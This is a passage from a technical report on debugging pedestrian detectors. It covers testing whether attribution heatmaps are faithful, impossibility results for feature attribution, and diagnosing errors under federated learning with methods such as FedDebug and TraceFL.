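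They retrain the detector on 2,000 additional leaning pedestrians. As a control, they retrain another copy for the same length of time on 2,000 additional pedestrians chosen at random from night drives. They test all three versions on new drives, counting each person only once:

| Detector | Misses among 200 leaning pedestrians | Misses among 2,000 other pedestrians at night | False detections per 1,000 images |
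|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 204 | 12 |
| Retrained on random pedestrians | 91 | 197 | 12 |
| Retrained on leaning pedestrians | 41 | 201 | 15 |

Training on leaning pedestrians prevents 57 misses, compared with seven for more training on ordinary pedestrians. If the engineers had skipped the editing test and collected images of parked cars with their lights on, many of those images would also have shown people leaning into cars. Misses would probably have fallen, and the engineers would have taken this as proof that glare was the cause.

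The new detector raises more false alarms, many of them for luggage in open car boots, so the engineers add images of open boots with nobody nearby before the next round of training. They still have to explain the other 62 of the original 120 misses, in which the pedestrian was standing upright.

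## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

In the invented case of the leaning pedestrians, the maps were faithful. The tail lights did lower the pedestrian score, though by too little to cause the misses. Engineers can't assume that a map is faithful, because some attribution methods produce maps that barely depend on the network. A team that relies on such a map may spend weeks testing a cue the detector never used.

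A heatmap can look convincing even when it doesn't show what the detector used. For example, if the explanation method favours sharp outlines, it will often highlight the pedestrian regardless of what the detector used, which makes the map plausible but not faithful.

A faithful map can also look wrong. In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023), researchers trained a classifier to associate aeroplanes with a blue sky and compared two kinds of map. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients as the image fades in from a blank one, highlighted both the aeroplane and the sky. A smoothed and squared variant marked the sky as the important feature. The variant did better on the researchers' tests of faithfulness, though an engineer might dismiss its map as a mistake.

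### Randomising the network

A map that explains a network should change when the network does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests this by replacing the weights of a trained image classifier with random values, layer by layer from the output back to the first, and recomputing the map after each step. If the map still resembles the original after the network has lost everything it learned, the method is no use for debugging, because it produces much the same map for a working network and a broken one.

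Plain gradients passed the test. For a model with two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient map is (w₁, w₂), so different weights give a different map. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, failed. Its maps hardly changed as the network's weights were progressively randomized, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines and needs no training. Such a filter would trace the pedestrian in a street scene, and people could mistake its output for an explanation.

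For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. The bird in the photo was still visible in the maps after several rounds of randomisation, but the ranking of pixels from most positive to most negative lost its correlation with the original almost at once. The bird stays visible because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from a blank image. Suppose four pixels have the values (0, 0, 5, 4) and the blank image is all zeros. Average gradients of (0.3, −0.2, 0.4, 0.1) from a trained network give the map (0, 0, 2.0, 0.4), and random ones of (−0.1, 0.5, −0.2, 0.3) give (0, 0, −1.0, 1.2). Both maps highlight the bright pixels, regardless of what the network has learned.

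Adebayo and colleagues also report that Grad-CAM passed, but that result depends on the measure too. Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as Guided Backpropagation's did when measured by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images.

A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network has learned nothing general about what each class looks like, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Gradient maps did change substantially, but Guided Backpropagation still assigned positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit.

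Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some of these failures may come from the images rather than the methods. If an image contains one object on an empty background, two maps may agree because there is nothing else to highlight. When they used images with several objects or parts of objects, Guided Backpropagation passed. Road scenes are crowded, so a method that fails on photos of single birds may still pass on road scenes.

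A method can also pass the test and still give explanations that are false of the model. Grad-CAM's maps change with the weights, but they can still highlight a person who had no effect on the score, as the example of the two pedestrians showed.

### Randomisation tests on detectors

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, repeated both tests on detectors. They explained class scores and box edges with Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and a SmoothGrad version of each. They then compared the maps from trained and randomised detectors by eye, using six criteria, such as whether the randomised detector's map still picked out only the object in question. The highest possible score was 7:

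| Detector | Guided Backpropagation (both versions) | Integrated Gradients (both versions) |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Guided Backpropagation did worst on Faster R-CNN because the checkerboard pattern in its maps remained after randomisation. It got full marks on EfficientDet-D0, where it works like a plain gradient because that detector lacks the ReLU steps at which the method discards negative gradients. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the quality of a map depends more on the detector than on the method. A team therefore can't rely on test results from a different detector.

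The evidence behind this conclusion is limited. The weight test used only 15 images, and the verdicts are inconsistent. Every method passes the weight test in the results section, but only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests according to the conclusion. The label test used only an SSD detector of marine debris, and every method passed, so it can't show that EfficientDet-D0 is better. Neither test included Grad-CAM, ODAM or D-RISE.

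D-RISE would probably pass a test that randomizes the detector's weights, and pass it easily, because it uses only the detector's outputs and a detector with random weights would rarely produce a box that resembles the target. But passing wouldn't show that the engineer had used enough masks, or that blacking out parts of the image was a fair way to test the detector.

### Removing what the map highlights

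Randomisation tests show whether a method's output depends on the network at all. To check whether a particular map is faithful, engineers can remove the pixels it highlights and measure how the network's score changes.

The deletion test removes the hottest pixels first and records the score after each step. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly. The insertion test starts from a blurred or blank image and restores pixels in the same order, so the score should rise quickly. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) tested classifiers this way, replacing 1.8% of the pixels at a time with a heavily blurred copy, which takes about 56 steps per image.

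The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) summarises a deletion test in one number. It is the average drop in the score over L steps:

AOPC = (1/L) Σₖ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)]

Here f(x₀) is the score for the original image and f(xₖ) is the score after step k. Suppose a pedestrian's confidence score starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 as an engineer removes the three hottest regions. The drops are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so the AOPC is (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.5. Some versions also count the original image as a step with no drop, which gives 1.5 / 4 = 0.375, so AOPC values are comparable only if they are calculated with the same formula.

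An AOPC of 0.5 is hard to interpret without a comparison, because removing almost any part of a pedestrian lowers the model's score for her. If removing regions in random order lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.7 and then 0.5, the AOPC is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.23. The map's AOPC of 0.5 is higher, so it ranked the regions better than chance.

With a detector, the engineer also has to check that the score still belongs to the same object. If two pedestrians stand side by side and the engineer deletes one, the highest pedestrian score in the image may not fall at all, because the detector still finds the other. Andres and colleagues developed a measure called D-Deletion for this problem, which takes the position of the box into account. They found that it worked well in scenes with several objects of the same class, although their images came from robot workplaces and not from roads. *Explaining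 What Machines See* (2025), a survey, describes a similar measure:

remaining detection = IoU × new confidence / original confidence

The IoU measures how much the boxes before and after deletion overlap. If the confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and the IoU is 0.8, the remaining detection is 0.8 × 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.4.

### Why weak detections distort the test

Deletion scores also depend on the detector's initial confidence. Suppose it gives one pedestrian a score of 0.9 by day and another 0.45 at night, and each deletion step removes a third of the original score. The scores are then 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 by day, and 0.45, 0.3, 0.15 and 0 at night. The two maps are equally good at finding what mattered, but the night map seems more faithful by the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better (0.225 against 0.45), while the day map seems more faithful by AOPC, where higher is better (0.6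 against 0.3).

*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) proposes sorting detections into bands by their original confidence and comparing the two settings only within each band. Any difference that remains is better evidence that the maps are less faithful in one setting. Dividing each curve by its starting score instead is unstable for weak detections. If the starting score is 0.03, for example, a random change of 0.01 appears as a change of one third.

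This makes misses hard to test by deletion. If a missed pedestrian has a score of 0.12, deleting regions can lower it by at most 0.12, and the engineer wants to know why the score was so low. A better test is to remove the regions that the map marks as negative and see whether the score rises above the cut-off, as the engineers did with the tail lights.

Very high scores also cause problems, because removing something important may barely change a score that is already close to its maximum. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) reports this problem for detectors of faked images and replaces the standard deletion score with one based on the ranking of regions.

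### The problem of unnatural images

Deletion tests have a more basic weakness. A detector trained on ordinary street scenes will not have encountered a pedestrian with black squares over her legs. If its score for her falls, the cause may be the loss of her legs or the unfamiliar squares. The score can also stay high even though the legs mattered, because at night a black patch over them may look like dark trousers. Similarly, if a map picks out exactly the pedestrian's pixels, blacking them out leaves a black pedestrian-shaped figure, which the detector may still recognise.

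Researchers have tried two main remedies, which *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reviews in a study of breast MRI scans. Hooker and colleagues removed the highlighted pixels from the training images as well and retrained the network, so that the test images resembled the ones it had learned from. If the highlighted pixels carried the important information, accuracy should fall more than it does when random pixels are removed. Several attribution methods did little better than random. However, retraining produces a different network, so the result shows whether the pixels contained useful information but not whether the original network used it.

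The other remedy is to fill the gaps with something realistic. The ROAD procedure estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise, which hides the outline of the gap. For a road scene, an engineer could use an image generator to replace a zebra crossing with plain asphalt. This is a more useful test than covering the crossing with a black patch, but the generator may alter other details, so the engineer still needs a control edit elsewhere in the image.

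The result also depends on how many pixels the test removes at a time, what replaces them, and whether it tracks the predicted class or the correct one. Tomsett and colleagues found that such tests rank attribution methods inconsistently (cited in Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*). D-RISE has an advantage in any test that blacks out pixels, because it builds its maps by blacking out pixels too. A fair comparison with ODAM needs a different replacement for the removed pixels.

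### Planting a cue and looking for it

For most images, nobody knows what the network used. Researchers can plant a spurious cue in the training data and check that the network relies on it, so that they know what a faithful map should highlight.

In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a classifier to tell birds from dogs. It scored 97% on backgrounds with no animal in them, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. The researchers compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with two versions of the correct answer. One assigned all the importance to the background, and the other adjusted this according to the map for the background alone. Every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98 for similarity to the adjusted version, but two scored below 0.08 on the simpler one. So even when researchers plant the cue themselves,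 the result depends on how they define a correct map.

The maps were less useful to people. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. With three kinds of map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for the sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for the model that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the maps for the second model didn't highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Ratings were generally lower for a model trained on wrong labels, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mainly because participants could see that its predictions were wrong.

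Maps were also little help in finding mislabelled training images. An image's map looked much the same whether the network was trained on the right label or the wrong one, with similarities between 0.73 and 0.99.

The next study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), was closer to real debugging because some participants didn't know there was a cue to find. The researchers used hand and knee X-rays and dog photos, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images of one class. They called a model faulty if adding the cue to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class, and sound if it switched fewer than 10%.

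When the image contained the tag, the faulty model's maps highlighted it, but the sound model's maps often did too, although that model did not use the tag. On the dog photos, the similarity between the sound model's maps and a map of the tag alone was between 0.73 and 0.81. So if a heatmap highlights a zebra crossing, that is weak evidence that the detector relies on the crossing. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it, because a heatmap shows where the evidence is and a blur has no distinct location.

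Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend the dog classifier for use. They told one group about possible spurious cues and not the other. These are the median ratings, where 5 means "definitely":

| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
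| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, participants did not clearly reject the faulty model with any of the explanations. The explanations did make them more cautious: the median was 3 with each explanation and 4 without one. Only participants who knew about the cue and saw concept scores rejected the faulty model. TCAV, the method behind those scores, measures how strongly the output depends on a concept that the user chooses in advance, such as stripes, so it cannot be used to find a dependence on a concept that nobody thought to test.

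*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some methods may help detect a cue nobody has identified. It measures how far the explanations of faulty and sound models diverge. The 2022 data from Adebayo and colleagues partly support this argument. On images without the tag, most methods produced only weakly similar maps for the faulty and sound models, with similarity scores of 0.32 to 0.42. But to use this difference, an engineer has to compare the suspect model with one known to be sound, and a team debugging its only detector has no such model.

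None of these experiments used a detector or road scenes. In practice, a fleet's team can start by listing the cues it suspects, such as crossings, pushchairs and bus stops, which often appear with pedestrians in its training data. It can then test whether the detector relies on each one.

### An impossibility theorem

Better methods might seem to be the answer, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit for a large family of them. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

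- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the output for this image and the average output for a baseline, such as a black image.
- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties. The theorem also requires that the baseline lie outside the range of changes the engineer is asking about, and that the type of model be able to represent functions made of straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks can.

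An invented example with one feature shows the problem. Suppose three detectors respond to the brightness of a pedestrian's coat, which is 0.5 in this image, and the baseline is 0:

| Detector | Score at 0 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.6 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.4 |

With a single feature, completeness fixes the attribution at 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 for all three detectors. But a slightly brighter coat would raise detector A's score, lower B's and leave C's unchanged. An engineer who sees only the attribution cannot tell which detector it came from.

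Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs of models exist for any two kinds of local behaviour an engineer might want to tell apart. For example, an engineer might use the attribution to decide whether the score depends on a feature near its current value. Across all the models the theorem allows, the guaranteed rate of correct alarms can be no higher than the worst-case rate of false alarms, so the attribution offers no better guarantee than a coin toss.

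The result concerns what an engineer can conclude without knowing more about the model. It doesn't mean that every Shapley map is wrong. In the example, the attribution of 0.4 correctly gives the effect of changing the coat's brightness to 0, but it would be a mistake to read it as the effect of a small change.

Attributions could be more accurate on real networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the attributions with the effect of changing a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, such as plain gradients, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images all the methods were comparable to guessing. The images were small, and each feature was a single pixel. Engineers usually ask about whole regions, such as a crossing, so the results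 may not apply to their questions.

The theorem leaves some options open. Plain gradients correctly describe sufficiently small changes. Methods that hide random parts of an image, such as RISE, fall outside the theorem, but nobody has established mathematically when they are reliable. Changing the feature and running the model again does work, if the engineer does it often enough. Suppose the output never changes by more than the input does, and the engineer wants to know whether a change of up to 5% in a feature can move the output by more than 1%. The chance of finding such an effect with n random trials is then:

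1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01 / 0.05)ⁿ = 1 − 0.6ⁿ

Five trials give a 92% chance for one feature. For ten features that may act together, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a chance of over 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. Those runs would take about 11 minutes at the speed Petsiuk and colleagues reported for Faster R-CNN. A real detector would need more runs if its output changes much more sharply with its input than this calculation assumes, which can happen.

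### Rao's argument about simple explanations

The impossibility theorem is about attributions, but Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, makes a broader argument about any explanation simpler than the model. Rao treats an explanation as a second function, g, meant to imitate the model, f, on every input. A function's complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it. If g is less complex than f by more than a fixed margin, the two must disagree on at least one input.

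If g agreed with f everywhere, the short program for g would also compute f. Then f would be no more complex than g, which contradicts the assumption.

The rule "the detector misses pedestrians who are leaning over" is far simpler than a network with millions of parameters. By the theorem, the rule must be wrong on some images unless the network is equally simple, but the theorem doesn't establish how often or on which ones. The errors could all be on images of random noise that no camera will ever record. *The Explainability Trilemma*, an essay on Rao's work, gives a similar example in which an explanation matches a model on every realistic eye scan and fails only on physically impossible ones. A developer who relies on the rule in a safety case would therefore need to measure how often it fails within the operational design domain.

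A single heatmap describes one output for one image, so it isn't a function of this kind. Rao's theorem applies only when someone generalises from heatmaps to a rule about the detector. Rao also argues that an explanation of a limited region of the input space can be much simpler than an explanation of the whole model and still be accurate in that region.

Some of Rao's further results need more care. One gives a minimum error for simple explanations of any smooth function, which can't be right as stated, because a function that always returns 0.5 is smooth and can be explained perfectly in one line. The basic theorem doesn't depend on this result.

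### When two methods disagree

An engineer who computes maps with two methods will often get two different answers. This doesn't always mean that one is wrong. Suppose a detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.9 if it can see either her head or her legs, and 0 if it can see neither. Three reasonable ways to measure the importance of her head give three results:

| Measurement | Head | Legs |
|---|---|---|
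| Drop in score when only this part is hidden | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Score when only this part is visible | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Each number is correct for a different question. The first row shows whether a parked car that hides her legs will cause a miss, and the third shows whether her head alone is enough. Averaging the rows or taking a vote between methods would answer neither question. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly mention a published example in which SHAP and Integrated Gradients differ and it isn't clear which is right.

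Agreement between explanation methods can also be misleading. Integrated Gradients and a simpler method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient both tend to reproduce the bright parts of the image, so their results may agree regardless of what the network has learned.

Explanations can also change when the team retrains the detector. If pedestrians in the training data usually appear on crossings, two training runs may produce equally accurate detectors, one relying more on the person and the other more on the crossing. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can then be faithful to each model, stay the same across models and put every pair of features in order, because a single ranking can't put the person both above and below the crossing. Engineers should therefore recompute the maps after each retraining.

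### Testing a map for one job

An engineer usually needs a map for one job, such as finding detections that depend on a zebra crossing, and a method may do that job well enough even though the theorems rule out general guarantees. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the job first, because the engineer can then measure how well a method does it.

Recent work on detectors gives some support to both sides. In Kolb's 2025 thesis, maps that had not been proven faithful still led to a concrete cause, though only in one case. But the 2026 work on confidence bands means that earlier comparisons of maps between day and night or between cities may partly reflect how confident the detector was.

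In an invented example, a team tests whether heatmaps show which pedestrian detections depend on a crossing. It takes 250 correct detections of pedestrians at crossings and edits the crossing out of each image. The detector then misses the pedestrian in 50 images, so those detections depended on the crossing, but still finds the pedestrian in the other 200. The heatmaps, which the team computed before the edits, highlight the crossing in 42 of the 50 dependent cases and 60 of the other 200.

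Highlighting therefore doesn't reliably show that a detection depends on the crossing, since only 42 of the 102 highlighted cases (41%) depended on it. But the maps can still reduce editing. Among 1,000 new detections of the same kind, the team would expect 200 to depend on the crossing. The maps would highlight about 408 of the 1,000. If the team edited only those, it would do 59% less editing and find about 168 of the 200 dependent cases, missing about 32.

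These rates apply only to this detector, this cue and similar scenes, so the team would need to measure them again after retraining. The team would also need the images, which an engineer at a federated server doesn't have.

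## Diagnosing errors when the training data stays with separate fleets

Heatmaps and editing tests both need images. In federated learning, the images stay with the clients that recorded them, so the engineer at the central server has the trained detector but not its training data, and usually not the frames in which it failed.

### How federated averaging works

Chellapandi, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Federated Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, found that most studies combine the clients' work with an algorithm called federated averaging, or FedAvg. Training runs in rounds:

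1. The server sends the current global model to the clients taking part in the round.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data, usually for a few epochs (complete passes through the data).
3. Each client sends back its new weights and the number of examples it trained on.
4. The server averages the weights, counting clients with more data more heavily, and the result becomes the next global model.

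In symbols, with nₖ for the number of examples at client k, n for the total and wₖ for the weights that client k returns:

new global weights = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Suppose fleet A has 9,000 images and fleet B has 1,000. For one of the detector's weights, A returns 0.2 and B returns 0.8. The new value is the average weighted by image count, 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, which is much closer to A's. If only fleet B drives in snow, the average keeps little of what B's training changed.

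Sending weights takes far less time than sending recordings. The large version of YOLOv8 has about 68 million weights, or 136 megabytes at two bytes each. Cherukuri and colleagues cite an estimate that a vehicle may get only about 4 megabits per second over a fast 5G connection. At that speed, the weights would take about four and a half minutes to send, while one day's sensor data would take more than a year.

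In synchronous training, the server waits for all or most of the clients in a round before averaging their updates. In asynchronous training, the server adds each update as it arrives, so slow clients don't hold up the others.

### When clients have different data

Data is non-IID when its make-up differs from client to client. Quéméneur and Cherkaoui (2024), in *FedPylot*, describe three forms that matter for driving:

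- **Unbalancedness:** some clients have far more data than others.
- **Label distribution skew:** the mix of classes differs. A delivery fleet in a city centre records more cyclists than a lorry fleet on motorways.
- **Concept drift:** the same class looks different. Pedestrians in one fleet's recordings may wear winter coats and walk through snow.

These differences cause problems because each client trains alone between averages, so its weights move towards whatever suits its own data. The average of two good detectors can be worse than either. FedProx, a variant of FedAvg, limits this by adding a penalty to each client's training error:

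local error + (μ/2) × (distance from the global weights)²

A larger μ holds the clients closer together but also lets each learn less from its own data.

Researchers often create label skew artificially by drawing each client's share of every class from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how even the shares are. At α = 100 the clients have nearly the same mix of classes, while at α = 0.1 a client may have mostly one class. Quéméneur and Cherkaoui instead used real differences, dividing the driving dataset nuImages among ten clients by city, month and recording. One client had images from Boston in September, and another had images from Singapore in January and February.

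### What the engineer at the server can see

The server has the complete global model, so engineers can compute any kind of attribution map, including those that need gradients. They are short of images to explain. The table compares what they can see under central training, federated learning, and federated learning with secure aggregation, a privacy technique that reveals only the sum of the clients' updates:

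| | Central training | Federated | Federated with secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Server's own test images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training images and labels | Yes | No | No |
| Each client's model | Does not apply | Yes | No |

In the invented case of the leaning pedestrians, engineers at a federated server could have explained and edited only the misses in the server's own images, and they couldn't have counted the leaning pedestrians in the training data. Quéméneur and Cherkaoui gave their server its own test set, which held a quarter of the images in one experiment. Such a set helps only with conditions it contains, so if it has no leaning pedestrians, the engineers will not discover that the detector misses them.

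Faults at a client are also hidden. One fleet's annotators may have left seated people unlabelled, or a dirty lens may have blurred a car's images for a month. Limited memory at a client can also cause errors. In Cherukuri and colleagues' experiments, training YOLOv8 on images 960 pixels wide took about 53 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with about 8 at 320 pixels. The smaller images lowered mAP on BDD100K, a large set of driving images, from 66.7 to 41.2. A car with little memory might have to train on small images, in which distant pedestrians cover only a few pixels. Unless the client reports the image size it used, an engineer could easily mistake the resulting misses for a lack of pedestrians in the training data.

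Secure aggregation hides even more. In a common version, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients have updates of 3, 5 and 4 for one weight. Clients A and B share the number 10, A and C share 7, and B and C share 2:

| Client | Update | Calculation | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 + 10 + 7 | 20 |
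| B | 5 | 5 − 10 + 2 | −3 |
| C | 4 | 4 − 7 − 2 | −5 |
| Sum | 12 | | 12 |

The random numbers cancel, so the server gets the correct sum but can't work out any single update from what it received. Real systems use much larger random numbers and need a way to recover when a client drops out during a round.

This protection matters to clients because an attacker who obtains a client's update can sometimes infer details of its training images. Ordinary encryption protects the update only on its way to the server. Quéméneur and Cherkaoui used such encryption and note that it is suitable only if clients accept that the server can read their updates. Cherukuri and colleagues cite a study that used secure aggregation to train YOLOv3, an older detector, with accuracy comparable to central training. Secure aggregation makes debugging harder, however, because a client whose labels are all wrong sends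 numbers that look as random as every other client's.

### From phone keyboards to cars

Google introduced federated learning and first used it to predict words on phone keyboards. For cars, the evidence comes mainly from academic experiments. Chellapandi and colleagues list studies from 2020 to 2023 on predicting steering angles and turn signals, recognising traffic signs, detecting objects and monitoring tired drivers. One study used driving data from Ford. Chellapandi and colleagues rate research progress as low for federated learning and high for central training.

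Researchers usually simulate the clients. Cherukuri and colleagues ran theirs one after another on a single data-centre processor. Quéméneur and Cherkaoui gave each client its own machine in a computing cluster. They also review a study that trained a detector on several Jetson TX2 boards, small computers of the kind engineers build into robots and vehicles. These experiments don't show whether any carmaker trains its detectors this way in customers' cars, or at what scale.

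### Does averaging make a detector worse?

Cherukuri and colleagues trained YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLOv11 both centrally and federally on three driving datasets. These are the mAPs for YOLOv8 at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

| Dataset | Clients | Central | FedAvg | FedProx | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 4 | 81.6 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 82.0 |
| BDD100K | 8 | 61.4 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 45.7 |
| nuScenes | 4 | 56.3 | 60.6 | 60.8 | 41.8 |

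They conclude that synchronous federated training can match or exceed the accuracy of central training. However, the centrally trained detectors had 10 epochs of training, while the federated ones had 10 rounds of 3 local epochs each. The federated detectors therefore saw each training image 30 times rather than 10, which may explain the whole advantage.

The clients also differed less than one would expect of real fleets. On KITTI, the largest client had about half of all objects and the smallest about an eighth, but at every client cars made up between 71% and 73% of the objects and pedestrians about 11%. On BDD100K, the largest client had 66 times as many objects as the smallest, yet the share of cars stayed between 55% and 57% across clients. The experiment therefore tests federated training with unequal amounts of data, but hardly with different mixes of classes.

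Asynchronous training did much worse than synchronous training on BDD100K and nuScenes. Cherukuri and colleagues attribute this to fast clients dominating the training, which makes the global model over-represent their data. If a fleet's older cars have slower computers and mostly drive in the countryside, the detector could miss more tractors and horses. But the comparison allowed only ten updates. If each asynchronous update came from one client, the BDD100K detector received 10 contributions, compared with 80 in ten synchronous rounds with eight clients. Less training may therefore explain some of the gap.

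Quéméneur and Cherkaoui made a fairer comparison by training YOLOv7 for 150 epochs in both settings, and central training won every time. They used COCO's stricter version of mAP, so the figures are not comparable with those in the previous table:

| Dataset | Central | FedAvg | FedAvg with better local training |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, similar clients | 73.7 | 57.5–59.5 | 66.3–68.3 |
| nuImages, 10 classes | 52.9 | 45.2–45.4 | 47.3–47.8 |
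| nuImages, 23 classes | 33.2 | 26.2–26.6 | 28.1–28.3 |

The ranges cover different numbers of local epochs per round. The plain FedAvg runs used a fixed learning rate, while the central runs used YOLOv7's usual training recipe. When the clients used a version of that recipe, they recovered more than half of the lost performance on KITTI. So part of the performance drop that seems to come from federated learning can be an ordinary problem with training settings.

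Even with better local training, the best federated detector scored 7% below the central one on KITTI, 10% below on nuImages with ten classes, and 15% below with all 23. The 23-class version includes many rare classes, so federated training may reduce performance most on objects that already have few training examples.

An engineer investigating a miss in a federated detector should therefore consider averaging as a possible cause. If the server has the failed frame and the clients' separate models, the engineer can run each model on that frame. Suppose the global detector misses a pedestrian in snow, but the Norwegian fleet's model finds her. The training data then contained enough to detect her, but averaging weakened what that fleet's model had learned. Collecting more snow images in Norway might help less than giving that fleet more weight in the average. If every client's model also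 misses her, the cause is more likely a lack of suitable training images.

### Finding a faulty client with FedDebug

With hundreds of clients, engineers need a quicker way to decide which models to examine. *FedDebug* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) adapts two techniques from software debugging, one of which is record and replay. During training, the server stores every client's model along with the figures the client reports, such as its training error. If the global model gets worse, a developer can go back through the rounds, add clients to the average one at a time, and see when performance drops, all while live training continues. Once the developer has found the faulty client, FedDebug recomputes the global model without it and resumes training from that round. Recording lengthened the averaging step by about 48%, but the added time was only 1.2% of a round's training time.

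The other technique looks for the faulty client automatically, without test images or labels. It relies on all clients having the same network design, so that their neurons can be compared one by one:

1. Generate images of random noise and keep up to ten on which different groups of clients agree about the class.
2. Run every client's model on one of these images and note which neurons are active, meaning that their output exceeds a low threshold.
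3. Leave out one client and count the neurons that are active in all the others.
4. Repeat this for each client. The client whose absence leaves the most shared neurons is the suspect.

Suppose four clients' models have these active neurons:

| Client | Active neurons | Shared by the other three clients |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 1 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1 |
| D | 1, 4, 6 | 1, 2, 3 |

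Without D, the other clients share three active neurons. Leaving out any other client leaves only one, so FedDebug would name D.

Gill and his co-authors tested FedDebug on image classifiers trained across 10 to 50 clients, one of which had trained on entirely wrong labels. It identified the faulty client every time. With two to seven faulty clients, its average accuracy was 90.3%, although accuracy fell to between 50% and 80% for the ResNet-50 network with 50 clients. With 400 clients, two of them faulty, accuracy was 75%.

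Real labelling faults are rarely so complete. When the faulty client had 40% wrong labels, FedDebug found it in about 58% of cases with one type of network and 87.5% with another. A client with only some wrong labels does less damage, at least on average. In one experiment, the global model's accuracy fell only from 73.8% to 71.1% when one of ten clients had 60% wrong labels. But overall accuracy could stay high even if the client seriously harms the model's performance on a rare class. For example, a fleet that leaves all wheelchair users unlabelled might have well under 1% wrong labels.

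FedDebug also treats the unusual client as the faulty one. In Gill and colleagues' non-IID tests, the clients had different amounts of data but a random mix of classes, so there was little to make the healthy clients differ. Among real fleets, the only client that drives in snow may look unusual, and removing it would make the detector worse in snow. The procedure also flags a client even when none is faulty, because one of the groups always shares the most neurons or ties for the most. An engineer could run it on rounds known to be sound to see how much the groups usually differ in shared neurons.

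### Tracing one prediction back to a client with TraceFL

FedDebug compares whole models and doesn't explain any particular error. The same three researchers, Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023), in *TraceFL*, developed a second method that starts from a single prediction and calculates how much each client contributed to it. An attribution map divides a score among parts of the image, and TraceFL divides it among clients. It can do this because each weight in the global model is an average of the clients' weights:

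1. Run the global model on the image and record the inputs and output of every neuron.
2. Work backwards from the score for the predicted class to find the gradient for each neuron's output.
3. For each neuron, multiply the inputs it received by one client's weights instead of the averaged ones, and add up the results. Multiply the sum by the neuron's gradient and by the client's share of the training data. Do this for every client.
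4. Add up each client's contributions over all neurons, counting later layers more heavily.
5. Convert the totals into shares that add up to one, using softmax.

For client k and neuron j, the contribution in step 3 is:

contribution = cⱼ × pₖ × Σᵢ wᵢ zᵢ

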